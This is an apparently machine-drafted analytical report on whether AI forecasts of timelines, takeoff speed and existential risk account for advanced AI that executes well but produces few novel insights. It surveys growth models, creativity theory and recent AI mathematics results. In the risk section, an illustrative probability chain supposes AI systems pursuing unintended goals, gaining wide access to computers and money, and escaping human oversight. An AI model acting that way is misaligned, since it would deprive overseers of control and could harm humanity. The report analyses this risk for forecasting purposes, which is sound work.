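# Do AI timelines and existential-risk estimates allow for advanced AI that cannot produce novel insight?

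## What timelines, takeoff speeds and existential-risk estimates measure

AI forecasters estimate timelines (when AI might reach some level of ability), takeoff speeds (how fast it would improve after that) and existential risk (how likely AI is to cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers). Each estimate depends on an assumption about whether AI can produce new ideas or can only recall and recombine old ones.

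Early advanced AI here means the first systems able to do most of the routine cognitive work of skilled professionals, including most coding. Do the forecasts allow for these systems executing very well but having few or no new ideas of their own? If AI turned out that way, which dates, speeds and probabilities would have to change?

### Timelines and time horizons

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated capability. In conversation, forecasters usually give only the median, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that the capability will exist.

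AI timelines usually forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the choice of definition can move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. (Language models drafted most of the report's text and its authors checked it, so it is more useful as an overview of the field than as evidence.) In a 2023 survey cited in the report, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two sound like nearly the same event. Part of the gap may be the time it takes to put a working technology to use, but different wordings of a single definition can also shift answers by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues add that a computer scientist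 who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because the first is forecasting when a system will exist and the second when it will have changed the economy.

Many recent timelines rely on a measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. For the best models of early 2025 this was around 110 minutes, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Chan, Winter and colleagues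 (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a chart that it updates as it tests new systems, gives horizons at both 50% and 80% success rates.

A time horizon measures how long tasks take a human, so a two-hour horizon doesn't indicate how long the AI works. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) notes that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that even on the original tasks the error bars have been about a factor of two in each direction. Nor does a task's length measure its originality, since some jobs take a person a month simply because they involve a lot of work.

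### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Most of the discussion concerns a feedback loop in which AI that does AI research produces better AI, which does the research even faster.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether such a loop could run on software alone. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with computing hardware and human labour held fixed. Software here includes the model's design, training methods, data, and scaffolding, which is the code around a model that lets it use tools or work through a job in steps. Forecasters single out software because a company can put an improved model back to work on research almost immediately, whereas chip factories take years to build.

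If AI tools doubled the speed of research once and progress then continued at the new pace, the speed-up would not be "self-sustaining". The definition in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) requires the growth rate itself to keep rising as the technology improves.

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If a company finds a way to run the same model on the same chips with half the computation, its effective compute doubles. If it also doubles its number of chips, its effective compute quadruples. In a software intelligence explosion, the hardware stays the same and all the growth in effective compute comes from more efficient software.

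### The growth equation

Most models of takeoff start from one equation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones on how ideas drive economic growth:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. R is research input, which one can think of as the number of researchers. The constant δ sets the scale.

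The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers who work in parallel and chase the same idea or wait for each other's results, which Ord calls the "stepping-on-toes" effect. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 2^0.8, or about 1.74, if λ = 0.8.

The exponent β (beta) is about ideas getting harder to find, the "fishing-out" effect. Its meaning is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate, the proportional improvement per year:

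growth rate = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays constant, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate to 66% of its previous value when β = 0.6, and to half when β = 1.0. A research field with a fixed staff therefore slows down indefinitely. To keep the growth rate steady, R has to grow β/λ times as fast as A.

Now suppose that AI supplies the research. If doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate varies as A^(λ−β). As A rises, the growth rate therefore increases if λ is larger than β and decreases if λ is smaller.

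If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, steady growth requires R to rise only three quarters as fast as A. R rises as fast as A, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and progress accelerates. If β = 1.0 instead, steady growth requires R to rise 1.25 times as fast as A. R still rises only as fast as A, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by about 0.87, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

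A factor of 1.15 is small, but it compounds. The table starts with an assumed first doubling time of 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for recent software gains in training efficiency, and covers ten doublings of A, a roughly thousandfold improvement.

| β, with λ = 0.8 | Growth rate after each doubling of A | Length of tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | × 1.15 | 1.3 months | 26 months |
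| 0.8 | × 1.00 | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 1.0 | × 0.87 | 15.7 months | 91 months |

So a modest disagreement over how fast ideas get harder to find is the difference between about two years and seven and a half.

Existing data do not show which row is right. Economists usually report the ratio λ/β, called r or the "returns to research", and progress accelerates when it exceeds 1. The ratio is 1.33 in the top row and 0.8 in the bottom one. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, a different quantity with the same threshold. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1.

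The estimate of λ is also oddly high. Averaged over those areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1 because it represents duplication, and a value of 1.40 would mean that extra researchers make each other more productive. Rapid growth in computing power over the same years may explain the high estimate. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger computers, in which case the true returns with hardware fixed would be lower.

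In the top row, each doubling is so much shorter than the last that infinitely many fit into about 35 months, at which point A is infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Something would intervene, such as a limit on how good software can get or the time it takes to train each new model, so the curve fits for part of the way at most. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same model and calls it "highly simplistic", but still treats accelerating growth as plausible enough to prepare for.

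### Risk as a chain of conditional probabilities

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Chan and colleagues, for example, name "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" as the extreme outcome of losing control over AI.

There is no record of past extinctions from which to take a base rate. Forecasters who show their working usually break the event into steps, and give each step a probability on the condition that the earlier steps have happened. Here is a chain with invented numbers:

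- AI that can do most AI research exists by 2040: 80%.
- Given that, some of these systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and have wide access to computers and money: 30%.
- Given that, human oversight fails to stop them: 40%.
- Given that, the damage is permanent and on the scale of humanity as a whole: 25%.

Multiplied together, these come to 2.4%. Halve any one of them and the total halves.

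Each step's probability must be conditional on the earlier steps. Oversight is more likely to fail where uncooperative AI already has wide access than it is in general, so a forecaster who multiplies the general probabilities will get the wrong answer. Changing one assumption can also change the probabilities of several steps, sometimes in opposite directions. AI that lacks new ideas might be easier for its overseers to contain, but it might also be less useful to people trying to work out how to contain it.

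A chain of this kind covers one route to catastrophe. Other routes, such as an engineered pandemic or a small group using AI to seize power, need their own chains. The total risk is at most the sum of the risks from each route, and is less if the routes overlap.

A forecaster who is unsure whether AI will have new ideas can split the estimate in two:

P(catastrophe) = P(insight) × P(catastrophe, given insight) + P(no insight) × P(catastrophe, given no insight)

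Suppose someone puts the risk at 5% if AI is inventive and 1% if it is not, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is not. Their combined estimate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 1%, or 3.8%. If they had never considered uninventive AI, they would have said 5%, which is not a large error. But if the chance of uninventive AI were 80%, the combined estimate would be 1.8%, and leaving the case out would nearly triple it.

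### Where invention enters

Invention can enter these forecasts at the date, at the speed and at the route to harm.

The forecast date for advanced AI depends partly on how "advanced AI" is defined. Among the definitions that Sarma and colleagues list, a system could meet "most economically valuable work" without discovering anything, since most paid work involves no discovery, but it could not meet the definition that requires novel scientific research at or above the level of human experts. The date also depends on what it takes to build the system. Forecasters can extend trends into the future with some confidence if more computing power and steady engineering are enough, but not if someone must first have an idea that nobody has had yet.

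R is a single quantity in the growth equation, so a thousand mediocre researchers and a handful of brilliant ones can count for the same amount. Ord points out that when A measures efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI workers keeps growing but none of them is cleverer than before. Setting R proportional to A then means assuming that the extra workers contribute everything research needs, including ideas about what to try. If AI can run the experiments but people still have to think of them, R will grow more slowly than A, and the worked example above no longer applies.

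Some routes to harm require an invention, such as a new kind of weapon. Others use only known methods. For example, an attacker could use AI to exploit published software flaws faster than the software's owners can patch them.

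## What counts as a novel insight

In this report, a novel insight is a concept, explanation or method that existing knowledge did not supply and that experts come to rely on. A newly measured melting point does not count, however useful, because it is a single fact. A result also does not count if a competent person could look it up or work it out by applying a standard procedure to published facts.

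Requiring that experts rely on an idea excludes worthless new ideas, but it also means that an insight may be recognized late. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, recalls Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that handwashing would prevent puerperal fever. He had a novel insight by this definition, but nobody counting insights during his lifetime would have included it. Any count of AI's insights over the past year could also miss ideas that experts will later rely on, and may include ideas that they will have dropped by next year.

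The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls an idea P-creative (for "psychological") if it is new to whoever has it, and H-creative (for "historical") if nobody has had it before. BACON, a family of programs begun in the 1970s, was only P-creative when it found Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law in the data that scientists had used centuries earlier. A novel insight has to be H-creative, since finding Ohm's law again adds nothing to physics. Rediscovery can still be evidence of ability if the system did not already have the answer.

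### Insight and other useful work

Recall, recombination, search and execution are methods, while "novel insight" describes a result. For example, a laboratory might want a better battery electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge between the electrodes.

- Recall is listing the electrolytes that textbooks recommend.
- Recombination is taking an additive from one kind of battery and trying it in another.
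- Search against an automatic checker is simulating a million mixtures and keeping the ones with the best computed score, without a person judging any of them.
- Execution is making and testing a mixture that somebody else has chosen.
- Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. A chemist with taste might see that the electrolyte is fine and the electrode is the problem.

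A novel insight might be a new explanation of why electrolytes break down, which other laboratories then use to design their own electrolytes. Recall can't produce a novel insight, by definition, but recombination and search sometimes do. Insight is also distinct from taste, since some researchers have few original ideas but are good at judging other people's, and others have many ideas but don't know which to pursue.

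### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden sorts creativity by how the new idea comes about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity stays within an accepted style of thinking, such as a theory of molecules or a school of painting, and finds things that its rules allow but nobody has seen. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as Friedrich von Kekulé did when he dropped the assumption that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms and described benzene as a ring. Chemists then spent many years exploring the compounds that his change made thinkable.

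Boden gives two good reasons not to reserve the word "insight" for transformations. First, scientists who make historic discoveries, including Watson and Crick, spend nearly all their time exploring. Second, there is no clear boundary between exploring and transforming, because any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before. Asking whether experts rely on the result avoids the need to define that boundary.

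In 2009 Boden thought that combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for AI. A computer could produce new combinations "until kingdom come", but it could not generate and prune them so that many were worth having, because it lacked the world knowledge that any adult has. Language models have since absorbed much of that knowledge, so if they still can't pick out the good combinations, Boden's explanation no longer accounts for it.

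In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) bases a theory of economic growth on the same gap between having combinations and sorting them. He treats new ideas as crosses between old ones, like the hybrids plant breeders make from existing varieties. He concludes that growth is ultimately limited more by the capacity to process ideas into usable form than by the supply of possible ideas.

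A worked example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* shows how fast the supply of ideas can grow. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs yield a useful new idea, there are then 149 ideas, which make 11,026 pairs. Of these, 6,076 are new, and they yield another 61 ideas. Within a few more rounds, each round adds more ideas than existed before it.

But somebody has to test the pairs. If a field can test only 1,000 a year, then at a 1% success rate it gains ten ideas a year, however many million pairs are waiting. So an AI that produced only recombinations could matter a great deal if it also tested them with little effort, but very little if it only added more untested pairs.

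### Whether explanations come from data

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that nobody can derive an explanation from existing data. People guess explanations, criticise them, and use observations mainly to choose between them. In his view, a good explanation is hard to vary because every part of it helps account for the facts. For example, the tilt of the Earth's axis explains why the seasons are opposite in the two hemispheres, and it would be hard to change the tilt without losing the explanation. The Greek myth that blames winter on a goddess's yearly trip to the underworld would work just as well with a different goddess.

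BACON is a doubtful counterexample. It derived laws from data, but its programmers had told it to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest. Boden remarks that the real breakthrough of Galileo and his successors was to ask whether mathematics described physical events at all.

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is the favourite example on Deutsch's side of the argument. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, points out that Einstein had little data to explain. Newton's theory had one known failure, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. Anyone fitting theories to observations would have kept Newton's theory and continued looking for Vulcan.

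Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, divides reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a cause or a new rule to explain something surprising. He thinks a language model given Einstein's premises could plausibly work out their consequences, but is "structurally incapable" of arriving at the premises because that takes abduction.

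The history supports the claim that physics needed a guess that the data did not dictate, but it is much weaker evidence that language models can't guess. A doctor who infers a disease from its symptoms is doing abduction in Zahavy's sense, and language models do that routinely. Zahavy's argument depends on a rarer kind of abduction, where no existing rule works, and one man's invention of one theory doesn't show whether a machine could do it. Deutsch claims less than Zahavy, since he holds that a computer could in principle create explanations and objects only to the idea that generalising from data produces them.

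### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI system could discover general relativity. In the printed conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he suggests training a system "with a knowledge cutoff date of 1910" and seeing whether it finds the theory, as Einstein did in 1915. He says, "For now, the answer is clearly no." At a summit in India in February 2026, he gave the cutoff as 1911, according to The News' *New AGI benchmark* (2026), which also wrongly dates Einstein's discovery to 1950. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026), an October report that Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, also gives 1911. Hassabis offers the test as one example of what an AGI should be able to do, and would want several inventions of that order before he considered a system even a candidate for AGI.

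The one-year difference between the cutoffs matters because the later one might include Einstein's 1911 prediction that gravity bends light. He based that prediction on his 1907 proposal that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Either cutoff would give the model this first big physical idea, along with the mathematics of curved spaces, which had existed since the 1850s. The model would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time and find the right equations, for which nobody had a procedure. Doing so would be a novel insight on any reasonable reading.

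The test would be hard to run cleanly because later text can leak into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on historical text, and a check for such leaks that uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can recall events from after its cutoff date, its training data includes later text. If it can't, that is evidence against a leak only if the model can recall earlier events, because a weak model may recall neither.

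A model that has read modern books can also recognise a famous discovery when the names have been changed. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a language model two rival accounts of a scientific finding and asked which one reinterpreted it. One pair was dark energy and the more conventional suggestion that dust was dimming distant supernovae. With the real names, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials, which would have looked like good scientific judgement on its own. After the researchers renamed everything, it was right in 48%, where guessing would give 50%. Special relativity was the exception, at 100% even after renaming, because it is recognisable from its algebra. Without those twelve trials, the score after renaming is 17 out of 48, or 35%. The model was small by current standards and the researchers used only five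 episodes, two of them made up, so the experiment is little guide to the best systems.

Passing the test would be strong evidence that AI can have novel insights, but failing it would show only that the system could not match Einstein, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

### Fish oil, move 37 and lucky guesses

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed a link between two sets of medical papers. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and blood vessels less prone to constrict. The other reported viscous blood and constricting vessels in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers and toes turn white and numb in the cold. The two groups of researchers did not read each other's work. Swanson found no paper that proposed treating Raynaud's with fish oil, so he proposed it, and a small clinical trial later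 found a benefit for some patients.

Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge", which is a fair description of why it is a borderline case. Both halves of the fish-oil link were already in print and a single inference joined them, so on a strict reading existing knowledge supplied the answer, and the link was a successful recombination. His method is a better candidate for a novel insight. It is a systematic way to find literatures that share a middle term but have no readers in common, and other researchers have since built a field on it. An AI that applied Swanson's method to every medical journal might find hundreds of treatments without producing a novel insight of its own.

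Move 37 is a stronger candidate for novel insight. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played it in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in ten thousand, so it was not copying what people usually do. It had learned from human games and then from playing itself, and it used what it had learned to narrow its search to promising moves. A computer could score every practice game as a win or a loss.

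In Boden's terms this was exploration, since the rules of Go stayed the same. Professionals later studied and adopted AlphaGo's strategies. A strategy is a method, so the strategies count as novel insights even if one move doesn't. Hassabis, in a conversation published by McDowell (2026), calls them "a novel idea" but adds that there are higher levels of creativity. His example of a higher level, in the conversation with Manyika, is inventing a game as elegant as Go, and nobody has a program that scores elegance.

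Suppose a program prints random hypotheses about the causes of disease, and one in 10,000 is both true and important. That hypothesis might meet every part of the definition, but the credit would belong to whoever tested all 10,000 and kept one. Boden describes a similar case, in which a team at the University of Sussex used random variation and selection to evolve oscillator circuits and ended up with a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. The team had to investigate to find out why it worked. We can therefore learn little about a system from a single success unless we also know how often it fails and who selects its successes.

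### The objection that everything is recombination

The no-insight hypothesis holds that early advanced AI will recall, recombine and execute well but produce few or no novel insights. But if recombination doesn't count as insight, perhaps humans have no novel insights either. Harvey combined the heart with the idea of a pump, and Einstein combined a principle about acceleration with existing geometry. Teng, an economist at Yale, cites Joseph Schumpeter's view that "new combinations" drive economic development, and many economists since have agreed with Schumpeter.

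"Recombination" means little until one specifies the pieces. Every book is a recombination of the alphabet, but there are about 10^143 ways to arrange a hundred letters and spaces, and knowing that a good sentence is among them doesn't help anyone write it. If the pieces are published findings, 100,000 of them make about five billion pairs and 170 trillion triples. Swanson was searching the pairs. Kekulé's ring was not among the possible strings of carbon atoms, so he first had to change the set of structures he was considering.

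Even if two researchers search the same space, they can differ in how often they propose something good and in how well they recognise it. Let p be the share of proposals that are good, s the share of good ones that the researcher accepts, and f the share of bad ones that he accepts by mistake. Then:

share of accepted proposals that are good = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The table takes s to be 90% throughout.

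| Good proposals (p) | Bad proposals accepted (f) | Accepted proposals that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

The first row describes a random generator that is slightly selective. If its proposals were a hundred times better, or its judgement a hundred times stricter, about half the ideas it kept would be good, instead of almost none. The objection may well be right that humans only recombine ideas, but there would still be a very large difference between a good scientist and a machine that recombines badly.

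### Four versions of the no-insight hypothesis

People who say that AI lacks insight can mean quite different things, and evidence that refutes one claim may not refute the others.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | AI produces no novel insights | One clear case, with the human contribution separated out |
| Low rate | AI produces them far more rarely than good scientists do, for the same amount of work | A similar rate on similar problems, with the failures counted |
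| Checkable only | AI produces them only where a computer can check the result | An insight that experts adopt in a field with no automatic checker |
| Poor judge | AI produces them but cannot tell which are good | AI's picks doing as well as experts' picks, made before anyone tests the ideas |

AlphaGo's strategies arguably showed ten years ago that AI can produce novel insight, so the open question is whether general-purpose systems such as language models can. Most arguments over recent AI discoveries in mathematics and science are about who deserves credit. If a researcher spends months framing a question and the model supplies the last step, much of the insight is the researcher's. A clear case of novel insight by an AI system needs a record of what the humans told it and a thorough search for anyone who had the idea earlier.

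The low-rate version allows for some discoveries, so no single one can refute it. It also allows AI to produce many insights in total. Suppose a good scientist has one insight every five years and a copy of an AI system has one for every 500 years of equivalent work. Each copy's rate is a hundredth of the scientist's, but 10,000 copies would have 20 insights a year, as many as 100 good scientists.

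The checkable-only version fits how Hassabis chooses scientific problems for AI. He looks for a huge space of combinations, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to score against. Mathematics is only partly checkable, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a definition is worth having or a conjecture worth proving. An AI's proofs would therefore not count against this version, but mathematicians adopting a new concept that an AI had proposed would.

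To test the poor-judge version, experimenters could mix the AI's ideas with human ones, disguise their origin, and have both the AI and working scientists rank them before anyone knows the results. They would then have to test some of the low-ranked ideas too, to find out which good ones the AI had rejected.

An AI that has good ideas but judges them poorly can easily be mistaken for one whose insights are confined to checkable fields, because in those fields an automatic checker can pick out the good ideas. Human experts could tell the two apart by reading everything the AI proposes in fields without a checker. They would find good ideas among the bad ones if the AI is only a poor judge, but none if its insights are confined to checkable fields.

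## Whether AI systems have produced new results in mathematics and science

Early in 2025, Cole Wyeth claimed on the discussion forum LessWrong that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". In February, he and the AI safety researcher Abram Demski asked the forum's readers for counterexamples, which Demski thought might well exist.

Demski's own example was a rumour about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. The chemist asked a language model, which gave a plausible cause and suggested a change that fixed the problem. The chemist then searched for the idea online but did not find it. Readers added other cases, most of them doubtful. Google's AI co-scientist had produced five hypotheses about drug-resistant bacteria, and one matched a result that a research team had not yet published. But another reader reported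 that the team had published a related finding earlier and had given it to the system.

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, was a better candidate for a new result. A language model wrote millions of programs in an evolutionary search, and a few of them built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. One reader objected that the model was only a component of a system that engineers had built around it.

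Wyeth replied that a proof of any open conjecture would prove him wrong, as long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose. By that test, his claim had failed by 20 May 2026 at the latest, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. But Wyeth also wrote that the standard was "conceptual knowledge production", and someone can solve an open problem without producing a new concept.

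### Erdős problems

The unit distance conjecture is one of about 1,200 problems on a website run by Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester. Paul Erdős posed nearly all of them, and he sometimes offered cash for solutions.

OpenAI's first big claim about these problems was false. In October 2025 one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but it had found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about, which was a useful form of recall (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, thought at the time that AI's most immediate use in mathematics was to speed up tedious work such as literature searches. He saw only "isolated examples of progress" on difficult questions.

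Real solutions followed, at first mostly to easy problems. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and forgotten, and that small changes to standard techniques were enough to solve them. They make an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance problem, on which mathematicians had already written many papers.

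There is some evidence that AI has also produced ideas that other people then used. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution from before August that relied on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. That comes close to the definition of a novel insight, although a few days is a short time to judge what experts will rely on. The number theorist Arul Shankar credited AI with "original ingenious ideas" after the unit distance result, but Physics World notes that his words come from OpenAI's announcement.

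Companies also choose which results to announce. In August OpenAI published ten more, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000, a figure that covers only the successes. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, acknowledged that it had tried other major problems and failed, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI did not say how many.

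Tao made the same complaint in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, he listed four faults in the evidence: companies announce successes but not failures, they often don't disclose the cost, outsiders don't know how much human mathematicians helped, and it is hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, designed a benchmark to avoid most of these faults. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A human who solved any of them could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours to work. It had no internet access or human guidance, and it had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which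 a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports that further attempts with Astra, using bigger budgets and various set-ups, brought the total to five.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
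|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The model made 172 attempts at the other 63 conjectures, between two and five at most of them, and all failed. It solved two of the problems every time it tried, so those solutions weren't lucky guesses. On a first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom found three different arguments among its successful attempts at problem 126.

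Problem 1 asks how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if every possible selection from them has a different total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 meet this condition, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, and their largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The problem dates from 1931, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Astra disproved the conjecture by using linear algebra to construct matrices from which one can build sets whose largest number is below any given fraction of 2^n, however small. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom reworked it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

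This is the clearest evidence so far against the zero version of the hypothesis. The problems were unsolved, the model had no help, and a computer checked the result. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem can be solved by a small tweak that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. A defender of the zero version could still claim that all five solutions are repackaged ideas, though that would be a much weaker claim than Wyeth's.

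The low-rate version also looks weak here, at least for solving problems. A 3% success rate is more impressive than it sounds, because mathematicians had worked on most of these problems for decades without solving them. According to Epoch AI's manually updated results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

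The benchmark may also understate what the models can do, because translating a proof into Lean can be harder than finding it. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results in most areas of mathematics. This time OpenAI also disclosed how many problems the model had attempted, which was about 4,000 according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

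OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. If every claim holds up, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it attempted. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the real rate could be higher.

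Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. A certificate shows that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but it can't show that this statement is the problem mathematicians care about or that the answer matters. SiliconANGLE (2026) made the same point about OpenAI's August results. Nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release.

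The other 58% have no complete certificate, so someone has to check them by reading. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. That is a low error rate for 722 papers, but it counts only the errors OpenAI found in its first audit, and few outsiders can have read many of the papers by then. The papers are also hard to read. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician's colleague looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and told him that, had he been a journal editor, it "would have gone straight into the bin".

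Mathematicians disagreed sharply over the release. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers, said a human who had produced its best-known result would get "an instant Fields Medal", the field's most prestigious prize. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields medalists had already signed an open letter warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics. A mathematician can accept that the proofs are correct and still share the letter's concern about what happens to human understanding.

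OpenAI made its most famous claim a month earlier, on 8 September, when it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and check it.

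OpenAI's result on a Millennium problem came with a paper and a Lean proof, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed in October that the Lean code does not formalise the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* also reports a later claim by OpenAI to have proved part of another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics. Nobody outside can assess this claim, because OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof until a committee of five physicists is satisfied that it is correct.

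The Navier–Stokes proof is a poor test of whether AI can produce novel insights, even if the proof is correct. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were working on the same problem, and they allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies it. If they are right, some of the insight was theirs. Outsiders have no record of the model's inputs that could settle the dispute.

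### The Riemann hypothesis

The result that impressed Kontorovich concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is about a function whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. The hypothesis is that all the zeros have a real part of 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", that no zeros have a real part above 7/8.

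This proof is unusually good evidence about novelty because number theorists have since worked through it. They had long expected any proof to need new concepts, but this one has none. Alexander Dunn, who helped develop some of the techniques it uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

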